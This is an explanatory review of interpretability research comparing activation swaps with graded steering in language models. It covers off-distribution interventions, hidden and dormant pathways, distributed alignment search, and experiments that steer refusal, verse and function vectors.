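In the language experiment, geometry helped predict behaviour, but *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found a case where the most orderly geometry had the least effect. The study recorded activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and compared the distances between these activations with the differences between the numbers' logarithms. In the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the two matched best, their rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, so the activations for 10 and 20 are about as far apart as those for 100 and 200.

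Cacioli tested whether the model uses this arrangement by training a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then pushing activations along the probe's direction at four doses. The prompts asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Cacioli divided the resulting change in the probability of the answer by the change from pushes in random directions.

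At layer 5 of Llama, where the geometry was modest, the magnitude direction had 4.07 times the effect of random directions, and the effect changed steadily with dose. At layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the ratio was only 1.22 and the dose curve was flat. The contrast was much weaker in Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the ratio was 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at the layer with the strongest geometry. The dose curve was again flat at the later layer.

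Layer 23 may still play a part in the comparison even though the curve along one direction is flat. Cacioli points out that the model may read magnitude there in a nonlinear way or from several directions at once. The direction is also uncertain, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in many ways. The probe was trained on digits, while the test prompts gave quantities in words, so the direction may have transferred better at one layer than at the other. The effect at layer 5 was small in absolute terms, with an average shift of 2.8 percentage points, and it comes from an exploratory analysis that Cacioli added after the planned test used comparisons so easy that the models answered nearly all of them correctly.

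The same study found orderly geometry for durations and distances in both models, but both models performed at chance when asked to compare these quantities. This may be partly because the questions mixed units. The activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were far apart, so a model could order durations within a unit and still fail to compare them across units.

### Comparing a geometric curve with a behavioural one

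If the projection at a later layer and the logit difference both rise with dose, a high correlation between them is weak evidence of a connection, because almost any two rising curves correlate. Even the steep S-shaped curve used earlier to illustrate attribution patching has a correlation of 0.96 with a straight line when sampled at eleven evenly spaced doses.

Comparing where the curves bend is more informative. If a projection at layer 20 and the logit difference both stay flat until s = 0.6 and then rise, the threshold probably arises at or before layer 20. If the projection rises steadily while the logit difference has a threshold, the threshold more likely arises in a later layer or in a direction that the projection doesn't capture. The comparison is stronger if it holds prompt by prompt, so that prompts whose projection bends at a lower s also change their answers at a lower s.

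Even then, steering could cause both the internal change and the change in behaviour without one causing the other. To test this, the researcher can keep the steering in place but reset the projection at layer 20 to its unsteered value. If the behaviour returns to normal, the effect depended on that projection; otherwise, it reached the output by another route.

The two kinds of curve can also differ because geometric measurements count every direction equally, while later layers may not use some of them. Suppose that the later layers use only the first of two coordinates. A push of (3, 4) and a push of (0, 5) both move the activation by 5, so their plots of displacement against dose would be identical, but only the first push changes the coordinate that the later layers use.

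Near a boundary, where two answers have almost equal logits, a push too small to show on a plot of angle or distance can change which answer the model gives. The same push might have no effect on a plateau.

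## Interventions that push activations outside their natural range

Researchers often regard swaps as safer than steering because a swapped-in value comes from a real prompt, while the researcher constructs a steered activation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that swaps stay "by construction" among the activations that inputs can produce. This is true of the swapped vector if the swap replaces all of it, but replacing only part can create a vector that no input would produce. Even a whole-vector swap can put the rest of the model into a state that no prompt would produce.

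### A swap that lands outside the disc

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use simple geometry to show how a partial replacement fails. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and those of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. One activation lies at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and another at the top edge, (0, r). Replacing the top activation's first coordinate with that of the right-hand one gives (r, r), which is √2r from the centre and therefore outside the disc, because it combines two values that the model produces separately on ordinary inputs but never together.

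Those two points are extreme cases. If both activations are drawn at random from the disc, about one swap in ten lands outside it. A partial dose can also land outside, since moving the top activation halfway gives (r/2, r), which is 1.12 times the radius from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Swapping both coordinates together always stays inside the disc, because the result is the other activation.

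They also measured divergence from natural activations in language models, using three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions, like steering at α = 1.
- Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace whose swap produces the intended answer, and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

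The measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other in a baseline comparison. Grant and colleagues point out that this divergence doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. The comparison didn't include a whole-vector swap, so it can't show whether swaps diverge less than steering.

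### Divergence that changes nothing

A divergence is harmless if the computation that follows doesn't respond to it. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes v that leave the output alone:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Here ψ is the part of the network after the intervention, and X is a set of activations. For example, if ψ computes 2h₂ + h₃ from an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃), adding (5, 0, 0) or (0, 1, −2) to any activation doesn't change the output.

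A change can also be harmless because it doesn't cross a threshold. Suppose a model computes two quantities, a and b, where b is about 1 when a is low and about 5 when a is high, and the later layers use only the sign of b. Swapping b alone can combine a high a with b = 1, which never happens naturally, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A change that does not affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

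### How a hidden pathway confirms a false hypothesis

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it undermines the claim, for instance by activating a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under intervention. Their example is a small network that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

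unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. The natural class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural class B activations, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate none of the units. Unit 3 is inactive for all four.

The average class A activation minus the average class B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and a score of 0.5, so the network now answers "A". The whole score comes from unit 3, which plays no part in recognising class A on natural inputs, so the changed answer is not evidence that the vector carries what the network uses to recognise class A.

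The table extends the example to other steering strengths.

| α | First class B activation, units 1 and 2 | First class B activation, unit 3 | Second class B activation, units 1 and 2 | Second class B activation, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

For the first activation, the hidden unit becomes active at α = 2/3, so keeping the coefficient below 1 doesn't prevent the error. For the second, steering works through unit 1 up to α = 4/3. The same vector at the same strength can therefore act through a natural mechanism on one prompt and a hidden one on another.

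Interpolating from either class B activation towards either class A activation never activates unit 3. Before the cut-off at zero, the unit's value is −1 or −2 at the class B activations and 0 at the class A ones, so it can't rise above 0 on a straight line between them. In general, a unit of this kind that takes the interpolated activation as its direct input and is inactive at both ends is inactive everywhere in between. This is an advantage of partial swaps over adding an average direction, although normalisation can break the guarantee and it doesn't extend to units in later layers.

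To confirm that unit 3 was responsible, Grant and colleagues moved the steered activation to the nearest point between the two class A activations. At that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the score is 0 and the network no longer outputs "A". The point is also the average class A activation, so a network may fail to classify even an average of natural activations correctly.

A hidden pathway can also affect the answer only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 and a separate context value both contribute to a third class, C. After the same intervention, the network still answers "A" when the context value is 0.7, so testing only that value would miss the pathway's effect. When the value is 0.8, the network answers "C", which it would not do on a natural input with that context value.

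### Training a swap to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a term to the objective that DAS optimises. Let ĥ be the activation after a swap, and h* the average of natural activations that have the properties the swap should produce. If the swap should make a singular subject plural without changing the tense, for example, h* would come from prompts with plural subjects and the original tense. The added term is

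L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

It is small when the swapped activation is close to h* and points in the same direction. A weight ε sets how much it counts relative to producing the right answer.

In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance while the swaps stayed as accurate. In a small synthetic network with two known features, a version applied only to the learned feature directions reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes not used to learn them.

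Across 30 synthetic training runs, divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on new classes. However, the runs used three different objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of that relationship. The method also requires the researcher to know which properties h* should have and find natural examples of them. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and that the added term penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence.

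### The dispute over dormant directions

An earlier dispute concerned whether learned subspace swaps find mechanisms or create them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described how a swap along one direction can succeed by combining two unrelated directions. One, called disconnected, differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other, called dormant, could affect the output but hardly varies between prompts. A swap along their sum measures the difference in the disconnected direction and writes it into the dormant one.

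Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal reaches the output through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant (always 0). Swapping the component of h along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced h₃.

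Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. They swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names. The correct answer is the same for both prompts, but the model relies partly on a signal about which position to avoid, so reversing that signal should produce the wrong name. They used DAS to learn one direction in the neurons of an MLP layer and another in the residual stream after it. They then removed the part of each direction that can't affect the relevant later computation.

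| What the swap replaced | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned stream direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

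Removing the unread part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but very little of the stream direction's. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful swap of this kind is poor evidence that the layer has learned to carry the signal.

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but they reject the word "illusion" because they regard the directions as facts about how the network represents information. They also count a swap that changes 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component which consistently removes almost half of the right name's lead is important, because a few such components together could change the answer. In their other experiment, on factual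 recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work on any other fact.

Their most technical objection is that the test for illusions also rejects h₃, the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. After they removed the disconnected part of h₃, a swap from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8. But they left the remaining vector shorter than length one, whereas Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line that the vector defines. If the vector is rescaled to length one, the swap gives 5, so the test would not reject h₃. It would not reject the illusory direction either, because removing the disconnected part turns both directions into the same one. The toy network has too few dimensions to show whether the test works.

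Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to interpret such results without deciding which directions are dormant. They prove that if an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately, ignoring curvature, to the effect of swapping the whole. In the table, the learned MLP direction has an effect of 46.7 per cent and the whole activation has an effect of −8 per cent. If the approximation holds, swapping the rest of the activation must have an effect of about −55 percentage points.

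An effect larger than that of swapping the whole activation is therefore not evidence that DAS has isolated the signal more cleanly. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the whole input. DAS had learned this direction using an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used an objective that targeted the natural effect size instead, the excess largely disappeared, and they found the same pattern across fourteen models.

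### A natural vector in a foreign context

Replacing the whole residual stream at every position of one layer avoids these problems, because the later layers then compute exactly what they would on the partner prompt. But this doesn't measure the contribution of any particular component, and swapping a single component leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

Suppose two attention heads both write +1 to the stream on true statements and −1 on false ones. Their sum is always +2 or −2. Moving only the first head on a true statement gives:

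| Dose s | First head | Second head | Sum in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The full swap sets the head to a value it takes naturally, but later layers receive a sum of 0, which no prompt produces. At s = 0.1, the head's value is slightly unusual and the sum is still close to normal, so the model's response is better evidence of how it behaves near its ordinary state. But steering at this strength can't show what happens when the signal reverses.

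At s = 2, the head's value is far outside its natural range, but the sum is exactly what a false statement would produce because the two heads happen to be equal. At larger doses, both the head and the sum leave their natural ranges. A steered residual stream also leaves its natural range at large α, and the model's text often becomes incoherent.

### What the checks can miss

The most direct check is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. It works poorly because distance counts every direction, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the swap through the dormant direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from the nearest natural activation. Swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 away, so a distance check would rank the swap through the genuine mechanism as less natural.

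Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in language models. They added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its natural range. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these false successes, where 0.5 is chance, because they were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance was more useful, scoring 0.53 to 0.84, when they included failed interventions and looked for any case in which a planted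 pathway supplied most of the decision.

Restricting claims to doses between 0 and 1 keeps a single neuron between two values that it takes naturally and rules out the extreme doses that some ablations produce. But it doesn't keep the surrounding activations natural. For a vector, the straight line between two activations may also cross a region that the model never enters, as it does with the days of the week. The restriction can fail even at the smallest doses. In the toy network, moving a fraction s of the way along the illusory direction gives an output of 1 + 4s. The dose-response curve is straight, yet the whole change passes through the dormant unit at every dose. A smaller dose reduces the divergence but not the share of the effect that depends on it.

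Steering with a random vector of the same length can expose general damage, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway that responds specifically to the steering vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so random vectors will hardly activate a hidden unit that responds to the steering direction. Steering will then pass the test while acting through the wrong mechanism. Vectors of equal length may also differ in how unusual they are, because natural activations vary more along some directions than others.

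Liu and Chen test later layers instead. They rerun the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The test identified false successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, scores for the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Comparing each layer's activity with similar natural examples helped in most of these cases, but not on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

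In the same test on unmodified models, no successful full swap depended mainly on out-of-range activity. The rate of such dependence was at most 0.2 per cent for mean-difference patching at strengths up to 5, and at most 0.8 per cent for ordinary DAS. On these simple tasks, the test gives little support to the belief that steering is much riskier than swapping.

The exception was a version of DAS from which Liu and Chen had excluded the main directions of natural variation. When they excluded one or four of those directions, about 30 per cent of its successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on out-of-range activity. The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. With planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of false successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that involved unnatural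 combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

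## Studies that used swaps and graded steering on the same behaviour

If swaps and steering both measure a component's contribution, the components with the largest swap effects should also have the largest steering effects. Several studies have applied both procedures to the same behaviour. Most use swaps to choose a layer or a group of attention heads and then steer there, so they test whether swaps find a good place to steer, not whether the two methods rank individual components in the same order.

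### How much agreement to expect

Suppose a component's activation differs by dᵢ between the two prompts in pair i, and gᵢ is the gradient of the readout with respect to that activation. If the later layers respond linearly, a swap changes the readout by gᵢ · dᵢ. Steering at α = 1 adds the average difference d̄ to every prompt, which changes the readout by gᵢ · d̄. Averaging the swap effects over all pairs gives

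average swap effect = ḡ · d̄ + average of (gᵢ − ḡ) · (dᵢ − d̄)

where ḡ is the average gradient. The term ḡ · d̄ is the average steering effect. The other term is zero if either the gradient or the activation difference is the same on every pair, and swaps and steering must then give the component the same score. They agree even if every pair shares an incidental difference such as length, in which case a component that responds only to length gets the same misleading score from both procedures. Agreement is therefore weak confirmation when swaps and steering use the same contrast pairs.

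The other term can also account for the whole swap effect. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question changes from A to B in one pair and from B to A in another, and the component's activation encodes the letter. The activation difference is +1 in one pair and −1 in the other. If the readout is the new answer's logit minus the old one's, the gradient changes sign too, so both swaps raise the readout by 1. But the average difference is 0, so steering with it has no effect, even if the model relies heavily on the component.

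### Steering the heads with the largest swap effects

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison, in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They steered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters towards refusing harmless requests, criticising a haiku that the user claims to love, and answering in verse. Each task had 50 contrast pairs that differed in a single word, such as "love" and "hate". They measured the log-probability of the model's whole response to the contrasting prompt minus that of its whole response to the original one, so the measure didn't depend on any single answer token.

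The researchers ranked the attention heads by swap effect, by attribution patching, by zero ablation and by how accurately a linear probe could use the head's output to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. They also selected heads at random as a further baseline. They then steered between 1 and 100 per cent of the heads with coefficients from 1 to 10. One steering method added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to the head's output, another replaced the output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts, and a third learned an edit from examples. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency.

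The table gives success rates averaged over all these strengths and numbers of heads. The columns for single steering methods are averages of the nine results that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report, one for each combination of model and task.

| Basis for choosing heads | Add average difference | Replace with scaled average | Learned edit | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap effect | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
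| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probe | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Zero ablation | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The best heads to steer depend partly on the steering method. Heads chosen using swaps outperformed randomly chosen heads under every method. Their advantage over heads chosen using probes was 0.14 when steering added the average difference, but only 0.02 or 0.03 with the other methods. When steering replaced the output, the probe-selected heads did better at verse in two of the models, with success rates of 0.45 against 0.20 and 0.33 against 0.13.

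*LocUS* (2026), which also selects heads for steering, suggests why probes are less useful than swaps for choosing them. Probes could detect the target property in many heads, but only a few heads wrote it strongly into the residual stream. A probe ranks all of these heads highly, whereas a swap gives a high score only to a head whose output changes the model's behaviour.

These averages are also higher for heads that work at many settings, including low coefficients. The result can differ at the best setting for each model and task. When steering added the average difference, zero ablation found the best heads of the three intervention-based rankings in two of the nine cases, although its average was lower.

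Successful steering was also weak evidence that the chosen heads mattered. On the haiku task, steering a random 3 per cent of the heads worked every time. On some models and tasks, adding the unscaled vector to all heads worked about as well as steering selected heads more strongly, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant.

All the figures in the table come from the same 50 pairs per task that were used to produce the rankings and the steering vectors. On new datasets, success rates fell to 10 to 30 per cent for sycophancy, and ranged from 40 to 80 per cent for refusal and 20 to 80 per cent for verse. This test didn't include probe-selected or random heads, so the advantage of swap-selected heads over them on new prompts is unknown. The paper's very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence, because the calculation treats 3,240 combinations of settings as separate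 observations even though neighbouring settings share a model, a vector and a set of prompts.

### The right sites with the wrong direction

In the multiple-choice example, steering fails because averaging cancels the signal. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) comes close to testing this. Its experiments intervened at no more than eight sites in a model, mostly chosen with gradient estimates of their effects. The direction at each site was either the activation difference within the pair under test, as in a swap, or the average difference over a separate set of training pairs, as in steering. A single multiplier, the dose, scaled the strengths at all the sites.

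For multiple-choice questions in Qwen3-4B, each pair was a question and a copy in which the right option had changed places with a wrong one. Two of the three selection methods brought the readout close enough to its target in all eight runs on held-out questions with the pair's own difference, but in none with the average difference. The same happened for sentiment in GPT-2 Small.

Zhang also reversed the sign of the intervention on the target prompts to see whether the readout returned to its original value. It did in 44 of 48 multiple-choice tests when the intervention used the pair's own difference, and in none of 48 when it used the average difference.

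The dose curves fit the cancellation account. On science questions, for each selection method used with the average difference, the readout steadily rose with dose in four runs and fell in four. This would happen if the average difference depended on which answer letters happened to be correct in the dozen training questions, but Zhang did not test that explanation.

Another experiment tested the sites separately from the vectors. When Zhang kept the selected sites but refitted the strengths on new questions, using those questions' own activation differences, the intervention recovered about 99 per cent of the target change. With the original strengths and directions frozen, it recovered about 2 per cent. The 99 per cent figure is inflated because the refit used the target values themselves. A related test on the questions used for fitting showed that the sites did matter, since interventions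 at random sites left the readout further from its target, on average, than no intervention.

Refusal in Qwen3-1.7B gave the opposite combination of results. All 48 dose curves rose with every increase across ten doses, for both kinds of direction, but no intervention came close enough to the target at its standard dose, and none passed the reversal test. A perfectly ordered curve shows only that more steering moves the readout further the same way, and the total movement can still be a small part of what a change of prompt would produce.

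### Choosing a layer by swapping

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that the best layers for steering overlapped substantially with the layers where swaps restored the most accuracy. It steered several models towards simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or past tense, and separately used swaps to find the layers that carried the task from one prompt wording to another. However, the reported ranges are seven to fifteen layers wide, and swaps were run only for cases that had already passed a steering test. Steering was more accurate in an instruction-tuned Gemma model than in the Llama models, but single-layer swaps recovered less, with an average of 0.101 compared with 0.275 to 0.295. The paper suggests that the vectors' effect in Gemma is spread over many layers.

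In a study of emotional tone, *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) found that swaps and steering agreed for good news but not for bad. The prompts described events such as being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, or receiving an email about it. The study paired both the good and the bad news with the neutral version, and measured the average log-probability of words like "congratulations" minus that of words like "okay" and "sorry". In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, copying the residual stream from a news prompt into its neutral partner had the largest effect 53 to 66 per cent of the way through the network for good news, and 14 to 27 per cent of the way through for bad news.

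Venkatesh then built a unit vector for each kind of news at its typical peak layer and added it to the last token of 50 unrelated neutral prompts, with coefficients (α) from −20 to 20. The good-news vector raised the readout on 92 to 100 per cent of prompts at α = 10 and lowered it on 70 to 84 per cent at α = −10.

The bad-news signal steered worst, although swaps had located it most precisely. Its steering vector had a weak, flat effect in the two Qwen models and a strongly reversed one in the Llama model. In the swaps, its peak layers were close together near the start of the network. The size of the largest swap effect also tracked how strongly the model responded to the prompt more closely for bad news (rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.68, ignoring sign) than for good news (0.11 to 0.37).

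A difference in token position probably explains part of this. In the swap maps, the effects are concentrated around the words that describe the outcome, such as "rejected", whereas Venkatesh took the steering vector from the last token and added it there. In an early layer, attention may not yet have moved information about the outcome to the last token, so a vector taken there would contain little of it. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also finds that steering depends strongly on which hidden states supply the vector.

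The choice of layer may also be at fault. Venkatesh picked the layer with the maximum change in the readout, but bad news should lower the readout. Unless "maximum" refers to size regardless of sign, this rule would favour layers where the swap lowered the readout least or even raised it. For good news, too, the study steered only at the chosen layer and didn't test random vectors, so it can't show that swaps found a better layer than guessing would have.

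Steering can even succeed at a layer where a swap does nothing. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), copying in a target prompt's activations at all later layers produced the target answer on every prompt, in both a Llama and a Qwen model. Copying them in at one layer had almost no effect. Nor did steering there with a vector scaled to the size of the natural difference. A larger vector worked in both models, and the paper compared it with other directions of the same length:

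| Direction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the target task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Difference between the prompt's own and target activations | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average activation change from other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Steering vector for another task | −0.028 | 0.665 |

The values are normalised effects, where higher means a stronger move towards the target answer. In Llama, only the target task's vector worked, but the natural activation had no effect at that layer, so the vector didn't recreate what the model does naturally there. In Qwen, a vector for a different task did slightly better than the target task's vector, so the result may reflect the strength of the steering more than its direction.

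Redundancy could explain why the single-layer swap failed. If later layers can still get the original instruction from elsewhere in the prompt, a change of normal size at one layer may not outweigh it. A much larger steering change might outweigh it, but that would not show that the model relies on that layer in ordinary use.

### Tracing the effect of a steering vector

Swaps can also show how steering reaches the output. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied steering vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse a request, in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated a steered run and an unsteered run on the same text as the pair for a swap. They then estimated how much of the steering effect passed through each connection between components, using integrated gradients over ten steering strengths.

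Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect on the logit difference. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also compared vectors built in three different ways. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through largely the same connections. Dissimilar vectors can therefore affect behaviour through nearly the same route, at least when added at the same layer.

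They then tested which parts of the attention heads mattered for steering. Each head computes attention weights and values, and the values determine what it copies from the positions it reads. Freezing all the attention weights at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by only 8.83 per cent on average, but freezing the values reduced it by 64 per cent. Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what the heads copy. A swap between two different prompts can change both attention weights and values, so a component that affects refusal mainly by redirecting attention could have a large swap effect but matter little for steering.

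The signal was also redundant within each vector, because removing a random 40 per cent of the entries left most of the steering effect intact. These results do not show how refusal arises in an unsteered model.

### Swap rankings across model families

A function vector is a steering vector built from the attention heads that score highest in a swap test. The researcher gives the model examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and records each head's average output. The researcher then swaps each head's average into a run with uninformative examples and measures how much it helps restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages from the highest-scoring heads, and the researcher adds it at one layer when the model runs on a prompt with no examples.

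The method's original demonstrations used only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on 11 tasks across up to 36 models from 14 families. They also tested task vectors, which are closer to a swap because they overwrite the residual stream at one layer with its value from a prompt that contains examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations that reached a given fraction of the accuracy obtained with five examples in the prompt.

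| Method | Half | Three-quarters | Nine-tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings already included a search for the best layer, and the wider search also varied the vector's strength and the number of heads. Its success shows that many failures came from the wrong strength or too few heads rather than a bad ranking. But almost half of the combinations still fell short of nine-tenths, even though Da Silva and colleagues always counted the best setting they found.

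The number of heads needed also varied. For countries and capitals in one Mistral model, the function vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, about 10 per cent of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Swapping one head at a time can rank the heads sensibly without showing how many the behaviour needs. If the signal is spread over hundreds of heads, each head's score is small and steering only the top few has little effect.

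*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar gap in model editing, which replaces a stored fact by changing the model's weights instead of its activations. The study used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find the layers that seemed to hold a fact, and then edited different MLP layers. The tracing results did not show which layer was best to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, they were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

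One possible reason is that an edit inserts a new signal for later layers to use, whereas denoising restores the old one. An edit can do this even at a layer that plays little part in recalling the old fact. The test of the heads in the study by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues was much easier to pass, because the swaps and the steering changed the same outputs towards the same contrasting behaviour on the same prompts.

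## Why a steering effect does not by itself establish contribution

Steering can change an answer at a layer where copying in the model's own activation from another prompt has almost no effect. That result is awkward for an argument that many steering studies make or imply:

1. Adding αv changes the behaviour.
2. The change grows with α.
3. Therefore the model uses v to produce the behaviour.
4. Therefore the slope or height of the curve measures how much v contributes.

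Steps 1 and 2 are measurements that a careful experiment can establish. Steps 3 and 4 are inferences about what the model does without steering. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that caption images, moves towards step 3 when it proposes steering as the way to show that a model uses a direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) contrasts activation statistics, which find only correlates, with steering, which "shows causal relationships". Steering does show that the added vector affects the output, but it does not establish that the model's own activations along v have the same effect.

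### A control handle and a variable the model uses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about model internals with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs:

- **Association:** do certain activations accompany refusal?
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** on this particular prompt, which the model answered, what change would have made it refuse?

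Steering with v shows that v can be used to control refusal under the tested conditions. Saying that the model "has a refusal variable" is a stronger claim, because it means that v corresponds to something the model computes and then uses. Instead, v might combine several concepts, be one of many vectors that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take.

In a pilot count of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. The count depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a rung, and they acknowledge that some authors may use these verbs only by convention. Researchers can test some counterfactual claims by running the same prompt with and without a given edit, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. Their warning that counterfactual claims are largely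 unverifiable therefore applies mainly to claims about concepts, such as what a model would have done had it represented a request as harmless, because nobody knows exactly which edit corresponds to that change.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examine a sparse-autoencoder feature that can steer Gemma 2 2B even though the model hardly uses it. The feature tends to be active on the names of people, films, cities and songs that the model knows little about. Earlier researchers had steered with it to make the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this effect, raising the share of abstentions on questions about unknown entities from 33 to 79 per cent.

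They then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name. A value near the top of its natural range raised abstentions by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. Setting it to the value reached in the published steering, which is higher than any they saw without intervention, raised abstentions by 12 points. The earlier steering also covered every later token in the prompt, which probably explains most of the gap between 12 and 46. Setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the test was sensitive enough to detect an effect.

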